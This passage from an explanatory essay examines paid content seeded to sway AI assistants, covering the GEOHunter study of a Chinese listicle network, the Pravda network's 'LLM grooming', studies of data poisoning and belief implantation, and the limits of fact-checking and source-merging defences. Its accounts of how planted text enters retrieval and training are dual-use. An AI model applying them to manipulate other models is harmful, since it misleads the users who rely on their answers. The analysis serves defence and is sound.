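This produced 3,755 accounts. The researchers analysed 1,985 of them and counted 466,357 placements. Only two articles are certain to have been paid for, because the researchers bought them. They inferred payment for the rest from wording and posting patterns, and could identify a client in the title of only 11% of the placements. In a check of 72 accounts, their rule accepted 60 of the 65 that an annotator had assigned to the network, but also five of the seven the annotator considered ordinary. The total is therefore an estimate, and it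 may well be too low, since the researchers think they found only about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts that such searches could reach.

Among placements for lesser-known brands, 96% promoted ordinary goods and services, such as cat food, dehumidifiers and exam courses. Listicles grew from 16% of placements on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese assistants were adding web search. New accounts posted most of the listicles, while older accounts changed very little in what they posted. A typical listicle is titled with a question, such as which brand of liver-support tablets is best, and lists the client's brand first.

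These accounts had a median of nine followers on Bilibili, compared with 913 for the genuine news outlets that turned up in the same searches. On Baijiahao, their median was in the thousands. A company has little reason to pay for articles on accounts with so few followers as those on Bilibili, so the Bilibili articles are presumably meant for search engines and assistants.

Listicles rank things, but they can also contain checkable claims. One article about supplements ranked its client first for a "lung-clearing effect" 87% ahead of the competition. The researchers did not separate true placements from false ones, so their results apply to this kind of marketing as a whole rather than specifically to text without false claims.

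### What nine assistants cited and whom they named

In October 2026 the researchers asked nine assistants for recommendations in nine categories where the network was active, usually asking each question three times. The answers cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of these. Counting copies on other websites raises the share to 7.2%, and counting every page that names the client raises it to 20%. The last figure includes genuine reviews and news, so the network's real share is probably in between. These percentages apply only to subjects on which the network publishes, not to assistants' answers in general.

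Network accounts wrote 18% of the pages cited by Wenxin, Baidu's assistant, and 27% of Wenxin's citations were to Baidu's own Baijiahao. ChatGPT cited no pages by known network accounts, though 16% of the pages it cited named the client.

A second test covered 14 clients with long-running campaigns. The researchers asked one question per client, such as which cat food to buy, and scored 334 answers from eight of the assistants. The client appeared in 52% of the answers, and a leading brand in the same category appeared in 68%.

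The researchers had no comparable brands without campaigns, so they can't say how much the campaigns contributed to the 52% rate, which sounds very high for brands that most people have never heard of. The gap between clients and leaders is also uncertain. Answers to the same question tend to agree, and once the researchers allowed for this, the difference could have been between 37 points in the leaders' favour and 7 points in the clients' favour.

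Repeating a question can also change the answer. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) collected 60,000 responses from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity and found that two answers to the same prompt put different items first 32% of the time. In the 14-client test, an assistant's three answers to the same question either all named the client or all omitted it in 71% of cases. The average over 334 answers is steadier than any single result, but it covers only 14 questions.

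### One king and four queens

One campaign promoted a bicycle brand that *GEOHunter* identifies only as Client 2. Between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements about the brand. Most were rankings, and many described road-bike makers as "one king and four queens", with Client 2 as the king.

When the researchers asked Wenxin to rank road-bike brands, it described this hierarchy in two of three runs. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. One was an article by a network account on Baijiahao, and another, on the car site PCauto, shared a 2,630-character passage with it. Wenxin cited both in one run and only the PCauto article in the other. Gemini repeated the claim from a network article on Bilibili. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, did better by naming an established competitor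 as king and attributing Client 2's title to commercial promotion.

A fact-checker could test very little here, because no organisation crowns bicycle makers and "king" could refer to sales, race wins or value for money. She could challenge the article's suggestion that the hierarchy is traditional by looking for uses of the phrase before the campaign began. But a large enough campaign can create evidence that its own claim is widely accepted. A quick search would find the phrase in the titles of 254 Bilibili articles from 107 accounts, which looks like good evidence that cyclists really talk this way.

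The case shows that several assistants repeated a ranking that a network had promoted. It doesn't establish which page each assistant took the ranking from, or whether PCauto copied the network or the network copied PCauto.

The campaign also changed format quickly. It kept publishing rankings for months after the consumer-rights broadcast of March 2026, but in the first days of September, 71 of its 80 new placements took other forms. Some were supposed corrections that warned readers that rankings and AI answers are misleading, then explained the brand's "real" standing.

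### More articles did not bring more mentions

*GEOHunter* found no sign that assistants most often name the clients that publish the most, as they should if the agencies' theory about repeated mentions is right. The researchers compared how many placements each of the 14 clients had published in the past year with how often the assistants named it. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.26 (p = 0.37). If publishing and naming were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

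The researchers then tested 40 more clients at four levels of publishing, asking three assistants one question for each client. The correlation between publishing and being named was −0.002. The assistants named the client in 11 of 30 answers at the first level, 11 of 29 at the second, 5 of 30 at the third and 13 of 30 at the fourth.

The category did seem to matter. Assistants named the client in 79% to 100% of answers in five categories, including exam preparation and home storage devices, but in at most 17% in four others, including cat food and air conditioners. The researchers found that clients did no worse in categories with a dominant leader. However, each of the 14 categories contained only one client, so the test can't separate the effect of the category from that of the brand. Assistants may name the exam-preparation company because it is good or well known, rather than because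 exam preparation is an easy category to influence.

This result is awkward for the theory behind seeding, and I expect an agency would dispute it. Articles could have an effect in several ways that these numbers don't show.

With only 14 clients, a measured correlation of −0.26 is compatible, by the usual approximation, with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.3. The 40-client test makes a strong relation less likely, but it has only one run per question.

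The comparison may also start too late, because a client needed at least 20 listicles and months of steady publishing to qualify for the 14-client test. The first few articles might get a brand into an assistant's answers, after which later ones might add nothing. That would fit the Fudan experiment, in which citations rose much more slowly than the number of articles.

Assistants do not use most of what the network publishes. They cited 4 of the 391 accounts that promoted the first test's clients on Bilibili, and 13 of the 62 on Baijiahao. A count of everything a client has published therefore consists mostly of pages that no assistant used.

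Finally, a company that assistants never mention has more reason to order articles than one they mention often. If the neglected companies order the most, that could hide a real benefit from the articles. The researchers tested none of these explanations. They describe all their results about assistants as associations, not effects, and say they can't tell what makes a category receptive.

The result is even weaker evidence about training. The count covers articles from the year before October 2026, but the version of GPT in the 14-client test dates from July 2024. That model can't have been trained on any of these articles, although it could retrieve them. Even so, the evidence counts against the simple promise that a client who buys more articles will get more mentions.

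### Pages published and pages retrieved

In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (July 2026), Zhen, Liu and colleagues put 614 questions to the web and app versions of Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen. For 4,493 answers, they compared the brands in the answer with the brands on the pages it cited. Overall, 8.3% of the brands on cited pages appeared in the answer. The rate was 2.1% for brands named on one cited page and 59.9% for brands named on 11 or more.

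*GEOHunter*'s volume figure covers everything a client published, while Zhen and colleagues counted only pages that the assistant had already found and cited. Suppose Tarnwick publishes 1,000 articles about its helmets and Osterby publishes none. If an assistant cites 15 pages, one naming Tarnwick and 12 naming Osterby, Osterby is far more likely to be named in the answer, and Tarnwick's other 999 articles make no difference.

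The count includes any page that names the brand, whether the page recommends it or only mentions it. The study is therefore one of the few sources of evidence on mentions in retrieval, and it suggests that a passing mention on one page does very little to get a brand into the answer. When the answer drew on a page for a comparison or ranking, it named 22.9% of the brands on that page, well above the overall rate.

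But these are correlations. Zhen and colleagues, who work for a company in the industry, checked whether brands that were common throughout their data explained the pattern, and found that the link with the number of cited pages remained just as strong. This makes fame a less likely explanation, though quality or suitability for the question could still explain the link.

If the number of pages itself has an effect, copying would be an easy way to exploit it. An assistant that finds the same recommendation on 11 sites may treat it as 11 separate opinions. The network described in *GEOHunter* reused 1,394 Bilibili titles on Baijiahao, about half of them within an hour.

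### Brands that the model already knows

About 13% of the brands in the answers that Zhen and colleagues studied weren't on any page the answer cited. These brands may have come from pages the assistants retrieved but didn't cite, or from training data. If training data is often the source, an established name has an advantage that a new brand can't remove by publishing pages for retrieval.

Industry figures fit this idea. Kumar (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, analysed more than 100 brands that use Ranqo, a service for tracking visibility in AI search. When Ranqo first tested them, household names such as Nike appeared in 73% of relevant answers, mid-sized brands in 44%, and small ones in 11%. Famous brands also have more web pages for an assistant to retrieve, so these figures don't show that training causes the difference.

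The startup figures that Martinez cites come from *The Discovery Gap* (Sharma, 2026). The 99.4% recognition rate for ChatGPT is close to meaningless, because Sharma counted any answer containing the product's name as a success, and the questions already contained that name: "Have you heard of [ProductName]? What does it do?" Even the reply "I haven't heard of [ProductName]" would count as recognition. The model was GPT-4o-mini without web search, and the products came from a 2025 list of launches, so the model probably knew nothing about most of them.

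The 3.32% for general questions is more informative, but there are ordinary reasons for it to be low. A model can't recommend products that are newer than its training data, and an answer that lists a handful of tools will leave out most startups. Only six of the 112 products ever came up, compared with 31 for Perplexity, which did search the web. Perplexity more often recommended products with more links from other sites (a correlation of 0.319) and more mentions on Reddit (0.395). Sharma obtained the Reddit figure only after removing 52 products with ambiguous names, such as "Cursor". A score for how well the product's own website followed GEO advice had no significant correlation with either assistant's recommendations. These results give some support to the agencies' preference for outside mentions over changes to a client's own site, but they are only correlations.

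The searches that assistants run can show more directly what a model already associates with a request. In an early look at 27 conversations, Mohanadasan found that ChatGPT's first search usually contained a brand the user hadn't typed. In Mohanadasan (2026), *ChatGPT Already Knows Who It'll Recommend Before It Searches*, he makes the case from 60 conversations, which is still too small a sample to support a claim as strong as the title.

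Another small sample suggests the opposite. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, studied 80 prompts that real users had typed into chatbots. ChatGPT searched the web for 20 of them, and Tannenbaum classified only two of the 42 search queries as branded. The two collections differ in date and subject, and a query can contain a brand name without being classified as branded. It is therefore still unclear how often assistants search for brands they learned about in training.

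When it does happen, the brand nearly always reaches the answer. Tannenbaum works for Aiso, which sells tracking of AI search, and also analysed 34,960 answers to prompts that named no brand. Each client was tracking its own brand:

| What the assistant's search showed | GPT named the brand | Gemini named the brand |
|---|---|---|
| No search for the brand, and no citation of its website | 2.8% | 3.8% |
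| A citation of its website, but no search for the brand | 49.0% | 58.4% |
| Both | 91.4% | 100% |

Part of this comes from the difference between strong and weak brands. To remove that part, Tannenbaum compared repeated runs of the same prompt for the same brand. GPT named the brand about 40 percentage points more often in runs that cited the brand's website, and Gemini about 49 points more often. This comparison is much better, but it doesn't show which came first. Reading the website may have led the assistant to recommend the brand, or the assistant may have already been going to recommend it and searched for a page to cite.

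### Russia's Pravda network

The best-known case of planting text for AI systems is what is now usually called the Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) recounts that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed this network of more than 190 websites, which spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages, in February 2024. According to Meduza (2025), the watchdog company NewsGuard reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and that leading chatbots reproduced its narratives in 33% of their responses. A month earlier, the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit organisation, had concluded that the network's main aim was probably to manipulate AI, a tactic now called "LLM grooming".

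As with the Bilibili accounts, the argument about intent relies partly on low readership. The Decoder noted that one of the network's sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports NewsGuard's view that the network is meant to influence chatbots rather than persuade people directly. The developers of the TildeOpen model removed the network's sites from their training data, which was a sensible precaution but isn't evidence that the network had changed any model.

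Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubt that grooming explains NewsGuard's result. They criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, using obscure prompts, and failing to separate answers that repeated a false claim from answers that warned about it. In April 2025 they gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 prompts, repeating each from Britain and Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited a Pravda site also warned that the claim was unverified or disputed.

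Alyukov and colleagues mainly argue that if the network had successfully groomed the chatbots, its sites should turn up for all kinds of questions. Instead, 14 of the 34 citations came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts, and the other 20 came from prompts the researchers had written to match details found only in Pravda stories. A search on such subjects finds little else, so they blame data voids, the same gaps in coverage that helped the Cactus Gravity Protocol.

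This convincingly explains the citations they found, but it is compatible with deliberate manipulation. Someone who wants to influence chatbots has good reason to publish on subjects that nobody else covers, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create such gaps on purpose. Lawfare likewise describes some chatbot errors as accidental and others as the result of direct attempts to corrupt the systems. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) treats the gaps as the target of grooming. The more useful disagreement is over how often ordinary users will encounter the results, and the low figures are reassuring. But they don't rule out influence through training, which could change an answer's wording without producing a citation or a false claim.

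Newer audits give very different numbers. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude repeated contested or false claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%, but many of these answers named the Russian source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34% of all its answers). Even these lower overall rates are well above the 5% in the 2025 study, although most of that study's prompts were narrow too. Because GDI deliberately chose subjects with little mainstream coverage, its results show how assistants answer questions about such subjects but don't measure how often those questions come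 up.

The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). About one in six answers supported or amplified claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, and 52% refuted them.

The claims tested in all of these audits were mostly false. NewsGuard used 15 stories that anyone could check and disprove, and whether Russia has captured a particular Ukrainian village is also a question of fact. The audits are good evidence that assistants will use unreliable pages when they find few others. They provide much less evidence about slanted text without errors, because a count of false claims doesn't include favourable descriptions.

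*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre, examined 18,263 answers from four assistants in an audit concerning the 2026 Latvian election. Of the answers to questions in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations of such sources. Nearly all the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions.

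These sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so gaps in coverage can't be the main reason that assistants cited them. The citations also didn't increase before the election, as they might have if a campaign had been trying to influence it. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame the way assistants choose sources in each language. The answers were generally factual but rarely told the user that a source belonged to a state. An accurate answer built from what a state broadcaster chose to report could easily be a selected truth. The published figures are only counts of sources, though, and don't show whether the answers were more favourable to Russia.

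## Why fact-checking misses text without false claims

A developer that wants to keep planted text out of its assistant's answers could check web pages for false claims before training a model on them or before giving retrieved pages to the model. With billions of pages to check, software would have to do most of the work. Such software can catch many of the fabrications that GEO firms publish. But of the four sentences about Tarnwick, it would normally reject at most the one about the impact tests.

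### How an automated fact-checker works

*A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) divides fact-checking into five tasks: finding claims, retrieving evidence, matching the evidence to the claims, predicting whether each claim is true, and validating and explaining the result.

The first task in fact-checking usually includes deciding which sentences to check. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) uses a common scheme with three classes: sentences with a factual claim important enough to check, sentences with a factual claim that isn't, and sentences with no factual claim. The last class covers opinions, beliefs, wishes and rhetorical questions. Only sentences in the first class go on to the next task.

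The program then splits these sentences into single claims. "Tarnwick, which makes its helmets in Portugal, came first in the European impact tests" becomes one claim about Portugal and another about the tests. For each claim, the program searches for evidence and gives a verdict, such as true, half-true or false.

### What happens to the four sentences

This process is meant to catch sentences like the false claim about the impact tests. If the program selects that claim, a search should find the results, which put Tarnwick ninth. But the program may not select it. *MultiCW* (2026), a data set for training programs that select claims, includes two screening questions that rule out a claim if it concerns an insignificant name or lacks public significance. A lie about a new helmet maker could easily be ruled out on both grounds. These questions make sense for protecting public debate, but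 most of the paid articles that *GEOHunter* found promoted things like cat food and dehumidifiers.

"For city riding we put Tarnwick first and Osterby second" is an opinion, so the program drops it without looking for evidence. It also drops a bare mention, such as the statement that a guide covers six helmet makers, because this is a fact but not a very important one.

A fact-checking program may well check a selectively chosen truth such as "No Tarnwick helmet has ever been recalled," because helmet recalls matter for public safety. It then has to mark the claim true, as a human fact-checker would.

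Some systems do account for omissions. *Task-Oriented Automatic Fact-Checking with Frame-Semantics* (2025) uses a scale on which a claim counts as fully true only if no significant information is missing, but it also instructs the model to rely only on the evidence the program has retrieved. A search for recalls is unlikely to return the date Tarnwick started selling helmets, so the model would have no sign that anything was missing.

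*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. This rule is sensible for context that a program loses when it extracts a claim from a longer text. If the text says John Smith supports regulation in one field, and the program keeps only "John Smith supports government regulations", it may find that he opposes them in another field and wrongly mark the claim false. But the rule doesn't help with Tarnwick. "No Tarnwick helmet has been recalled in the eight months since sales began" would impress a buyer much less than the shorter version, but both are true, so by this test the shorter version isn't missing anything.

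### A conclusion that no page states

Suppose Tarnwick pays for 500 pages, of which 300 only mention it, 150 rank it first and 50 contain a selected true claim. A perfect fact-checker will drop the first 450 because they make no checkable claims, and mark the claims on the other 50 true. Its output won't show that 500 pages now pair a new company with safety, though that number is what should affect a model that learns from co-occurrence. If a page claimed that Tarnwick has an outstanding safety record, the fact-checker would find no good evidence for it, but none of the pages makes that claim.

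Splitting a text into claims can also remove what it implies. Suppose a text says, "Osterby recalled two helmets last year. Tarnwick has never recalled one." Both claims may be true, but a program that checks them separately will miss the unfair comparison. *SoK* (2026), a survey of fact-checking methods based on formal logic, acknowledges that a claim can be logically sound and still mislead, because readers infer more than the evidence supports.

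Language models make such inferences too. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) showed models sets of true posts that suggested, without stating, each of 1,090 rumours about six news events. When asked whether the posts supported the rumour, 12 of the 14 models accepted it more than 65% of the time. In one case, the posts placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, at the start of the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and later reported his death. The model concluded that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths. Acceptance stayed above 50% even when the researchers took a majority vote of five runs or asked another model to review the posts and the five reports.

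Some of these inferences were more reasonable than others. For example, for a rumour that a plane had disappeared from radar at 9:39, the posts reported a lost signal and a timestamp of 9:39. The question also named the rumour, which may have made the models more likely to accept it. The models read the posts in their prompts, so the experiment applies to retrieval, not training. Even so, it is strong evidence that a model can reach an unsupported conclusion from pages in which a fact-checker would find no errors.

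### True headlines about vaccines

The best evidence that accurate text can do more harm than lies comes from human readers. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied links about COVID-19 vaccines shared on Facebook in 2021. The platform's fact-checkers flagged false stories, which limited their impact, but often didn't flag accurate stories that encouraged doubt. One was a Chicago Tribune article about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. The headline gives selected facts without stating that the vaccine killed him.

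According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the unflagged stories were less persuasive than the flagged ones but reached far more people. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* estimates that the flagged falsehoods had 46 times less influence overall.

A story's total effect is roughly its effect on each reader multiplied by the number of readers. In an invented example, an accurate story with half the effect of a false one on each reader but 92 times as many readers would have 46 times the total effect. The researchers' figure is an estimate of this kind, not a count of people who refused a vaccine.

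It doesn't transfer directly to language models, because the number of people who read an article doesn't directly affect training. The nearest equivalent is the number of copies in the training data. A filter that removed only false claims would keep every copy of the Tribune story.

### Checking an answer against its sources

Developers and researchers can also check the answer instead of the pages. A groundedness check tests whether the answer's cited sources support it. Martinez describes an early audit of four AI search products in which the cited sources fully supported only 51.5% of sentences.

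Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026) ran a much larger check. They entered 55,393 trending searches into Google over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 AI Overviews. They then used a language model to split the overviews into single claims and compare 98,020 of those claims with the text of the cited pages.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
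| Clear | A cited page states the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No page addresses it | 7.0% |

The last three add up to the paper's main figure, 11.0% of claims unsupported. The true rate may be lower, because Xu and colleagues didn't collect text from social media and video sites. If pages on those sites supported every claim marked unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The check seems reliable, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

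These figures are fairly reassuring about how often the model makes things up, but they don't show whether its sources deserve trust. Suppose Tarnwick pays for a listicle that calls it the top choice for city riding, and an overview repeats the claim and cites the listicle. The verdict would be "clear". If the overview instead called Tarnwick a new company with little testing behind it, and no cited page addressed this, the verdict would be "omitted". An assistant that follows its sources more closely will score better on this check, but it may also repeat planted text more faithfully. *GEOHunter* makes the same objection, citing the bicycle ranking that several assistants repeated.

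Xu and colleagues measured the credibility of the cited websites and found it largely unrelated to whether the pages supported the claims. Their results also provide little evidence about shopping, because half of the searches were about sports and only 23 of the overviews answered shopping queries.

A groundedness check also needs a claim and a citation. Under Xu and colleagues' rules, a valid claim must be about the world, not a source, so "one guide to helmet safety covers Tarnwick" wouldn't qualify. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical AI Overviews, identified 24,060 statements but could score only 12,175, because the others had no citation or cited pages that the researchers couldn't fully recover. An association that a model learned in training may well appear in statements without citations, and it may not appear as a statement at all. For example, an overview that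 names Tarnwick before Osterby can make the same claims as one that names Osterby first.

### Databases of false claims and true relationships

A developer can compare text with a list of known falsehoods instead of checking every claim from scratch. NewsGuard's *False Claim Fingerprints* is a database of "provably false narratives" that the company compiles by monitoring more than 35,000 sources. NewsGuard's *Detox Your AI* offers the database to AI companies to protect both training data and retrieved pages.

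A list of false claims is useful because chatbots often repeat them. In January 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. But NewsGuard adds a claim to its database only if it is provably false. An analyst who noticed Tarnwick's lie about the impact tests could add it, but not a ranking that puts Tarnwick first, even if that ranking appeared on 10,000 websites.

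A knowledge graph lists relationships that experts accept, such as that a certain drug treats a certain disease. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) used one to screen the output of medical models. According to NYU Langone, they had found that replacing as little as 0.001% of a model's training data with misinformation made it more likely to give harmful answers. AMPLYFI's *Data poisoning the silent threat to medical market intelligence and LLMs* explains that the filter extracts medical phrases from the model's answer, looks them up in the graph, and flags any that match no accepted relationship. The filter could catch about 90% of the harmful content, according to the trade report *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*.

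That result is impressive for the false medical statements the filter was built to catch, but it is unlikely to carry over to associative seeding. For example, a drug company's articles might lead a model to bring up one painkiller whenever a user mentions a headache. "This drug relieves headaches" matches the graph, so the answer passes the filter even if the model rarely mentions equally good alternatives.

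Checking text against a knowledge graph can't verify an opinion such as "Tarnwick is a reliable brand", because no graph contains an agreed relationship between a helmet maker and "reliable". A filter that flags everything it can't match would flag that sentence, but it would also flag every honest opinion about Osterby.

### Whether corrections help

Once a false claim has reached a model, publishing a correction may not fix later models, because the correction may not get into their training data. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examines European Union law, internet standards and retracted scientific papers. The EU, for example, publishes its corrections separately and leaves the original text unchanged, so a data set that contains the original lacks the correction unless its compiler added it.

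Even if the correction gets into the training data, a model might learn the pairing from it and not the denial. The Andoria experiment raised this worry because the word "not" made little difference to models trained on plain statements. But its training text contained no denials, so the experiment did not test this directly.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing denials in *Believe It or Not*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents for each false claim. The claims ranged from plausible ones, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022, to absurd ones, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. When the documents carried disclaimers, the model's belief weakened only for the absurd claims. It seems to have learned the plausible ones despite the disclaimers.

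Slocum and colleagues also told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, but its belief in the false claim fell only slightly. The training documents were full of supporting detail, though, so the result may not hold for a short sentence such as "Tarnwick is not reliable".

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested text that corrects a claim without repeating it. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the misleading posts, on corrected versions, or on unrelated text, and asked each for summaries and briefings about the fires. The models trained on the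 misleading posts reported arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for the unrelated text. Training on the corrected posts therefore taught the models little or nothing of the false story.

A second test varied the number and the wording separately. Models trained on passages that gave the correct number, 24, but described "arrests for arson" asserted such arrests in 7 of 12 answers. The same wording with the inflated number led to 8 of 12, and accurate wording led to none with either number. A fact-checker who verified only the number would have missed the wording that caused the false answers. However, that wording was itself misleading about what police had done, so this isn't a test of text without false claims, and 12 answers per condition is very few.

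Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair models that had learned something false. They trained models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and then continued training on either text that left out the affected countries or the true statements. Text that left out the countries didn't help, and in one experiment answers beginning with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements restored the facts, and the models then preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons.

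But the repair was incomplete. In a guessing game, a fixed program used a model's yes-or-no answers to pick a country's capital from eight cities. With models that had been trained on the false statements and then corrected, the program picked the right city 10.8% of the time, slightly less than chance. With models that had received the same correction but had never been trained on the false statements, it picked the right city 88.4% of the time.

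This doesn't show that the false association survived. The program picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so the corrected models had mostly lost the ability to give useful answers in the game. The damage was also much smaller when the false statements appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them, which is closer to what happens on the web: accuracy after correction was then 82.7%.

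All of these remedies need a false claim to correct. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes adding labeled falsehoods to the training data, each with a correction, so that models learn to reject them. A developer could do this with the sentence about the impact tests. There is no correction to attach to the helmet guide, because the guide does cover Tarnwick. Osterby could publish the fact that Tarnwick is eight months old, but none of these experiments tested whether adding missing context weakens an association.

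### What fact-checking does catch

GEO still involves a lot of fabrication. Fact-checkers can easily expose invented products such as the Apollo-9 wristband, along with any reviews of them. If the product is real, a shop can check reviews against its sales records, but an outside fact-checker usually can't.

Invented statistics are even easier to detect, and a simple program caught them in the experiment with identical products. Such checks can be very accurate when the evidence is in a standard form. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which checks financial claims against companies' official filings. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

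Removing fabrications would make some campaigns less effective, but it wouldn't stop them. The most successful method in the product experiment rarely invented numbers, so a firm could stop inventing them without losing much effectiveness.

Official records seem to help even without a separate fact-checking step. *GEOHunter* reports that when assistants were asked whether a stock-advisory company in the network was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned its regulatory penalty, even though the network publishes articles defending its clients. Such records may help buyers who think to ask about a company's reputation, but they offer no protection against a new company such as Tarnwick, which has no record yet.

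### Checking for missing context

People often object to accurate statements because of what they leave out. On the social network X, users can write Community Notes that appear below misleading posts. *Fact-check?* (2026) examines notes on posts whose central claim passed an independent fact-check. Its categories include notes that add missing context or object to what a post implies. A developer could try to automate this kind of review by asking a model whether a text is misleading rather than false.

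Checking text for misleading claims could also flag many honest statements. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to score how misleading 2,159 claims were, and compared the scores with verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. With the cutoff the researchers chose, the model correctly classified 92.3% of the false or mostly false claims but only 52.2% of the true or mostly true ones.

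Suppose a developer used this check on 1,000 sentences, 50 of them misleading. Even if it caught misleading truths as often as it catches falsehoods, it would flag about 46 of the 50, along with about 454 honest sentences. The actual error rate could be lower, because PolitiFact tends to check contentious statements and some of the true claims in the test may have been misleading.

Hu and colleagues had more success by checking the conclusion instead of the posts. Their program looks for a single post that directly supports the conclusion, and warns the model if it finds none. These warnings made four models 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate at deciding which claims to accept. The method separates rumours from other claims best when the claim is about a single fact, such as a number or a person's identity.

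This could help with selected truths. If an assistant combined the missing recalls, the surgeon on the board and the engineers from Osterby into "Tarnwick has the best safety record", the program would find no page that directly supports that conclusion. It would help much less with opinions, because a paid listicle that calls Tarnwick the safest choice does support the conclusion directly. Bare mentions may make the name come up more often without producing any conclusion to check.

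*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces a harder test for fact-checking programs, using texts that combine individually correct claims into a wrong overall story. The texts retell television episodes and books, so a program can compare each one with the original. A program checking text about a helmet maker has no original that shows how often the maker's name should appear beside "safety".

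## Defences that examine sources and patterns

Several defences examine who published a page, when, and how it relates to other pages. They don't depend on finding a false sentence, so in principle they work on rankings and bare mentions as well as lies. A fact-checker who reads Tarnwick's 500 paid pages one at a time may find no errors, but comparing the pages might show that 40 accounts published them, often on the same mornings and under nearly the same titles.

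### Counting one campaign as one source

*GEOHunter* recommends that AI search companies treat pages from one coordinated group as a single source. Before the model writes its answer, the system would merge copied pages and pages with near-identical titles from different sites. It would also take into account what an account has published before, as well as which platform hosts it. If 11 of the 15 pages an assistant retrieves about helmets come from one campaign, they would count as one recommendation instead of 11.

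The network that the researchers mapped had many patterns that such a system could detect. One title pattern, for a top ten of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. Of the 17 articles on one Baijiahao account, 16 had the same title as an article on a particular Bilibili account, with a median gap of half a minute. The accounts also kept coordinating as the style of their articles changed. Rankings fell from 50% of the main Bilibili accounts' placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, so a filter that looked for rankings would have missed a growing share of the placements.

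An annotator agreed with 92.3% of the accounts that the researchers' rule identified as part of the network (its precision). The rule also found 92.3% of the accounts that the annotator placed in the network (its recall). However, 65 of the 72 accounts in the test belonged to the network, so a rule that accepted every account would have had a precision of 90.3% (65/72) and a recall of 100%. The researchers' rule rejected only two of the seven ordinary accounts. Because that sample is so small, the true rejection rate for such accounts could be anywhere from 8% to 64%.

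This would matter if a platform used the rule to remove accounts. Suppose 500 of its 10,000 accounts belong to a network. At the measured recall, the rule would flag about 460 of them. Even at the top of that range, it would also flag 36% of the 9,500 ordinary accounts, or 3,420, so nearly nine out of ten flagged accounts would be innocent. The real result would probably be much better, because most ordinary accounts never promote the kind of client the rule targets, but the test can't confirm this. The rule also flagged 51 genuine news outlets that carry sponsored content, and the researchers then set those outlets aside.

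Merging pages does less harm than removing accounts when the system makes a mistake. If Osterby launches a helmet and a dozen shops post its press release on the same day, counting those posts as one source seems fair, and nobody loses a page. But *GEOHunter* did not test whether merging changes an assistant's answers. A GEO firm could respond by spacing out its articles and having a language model write each one from scratch.

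### Ranking pages by how well they fit together

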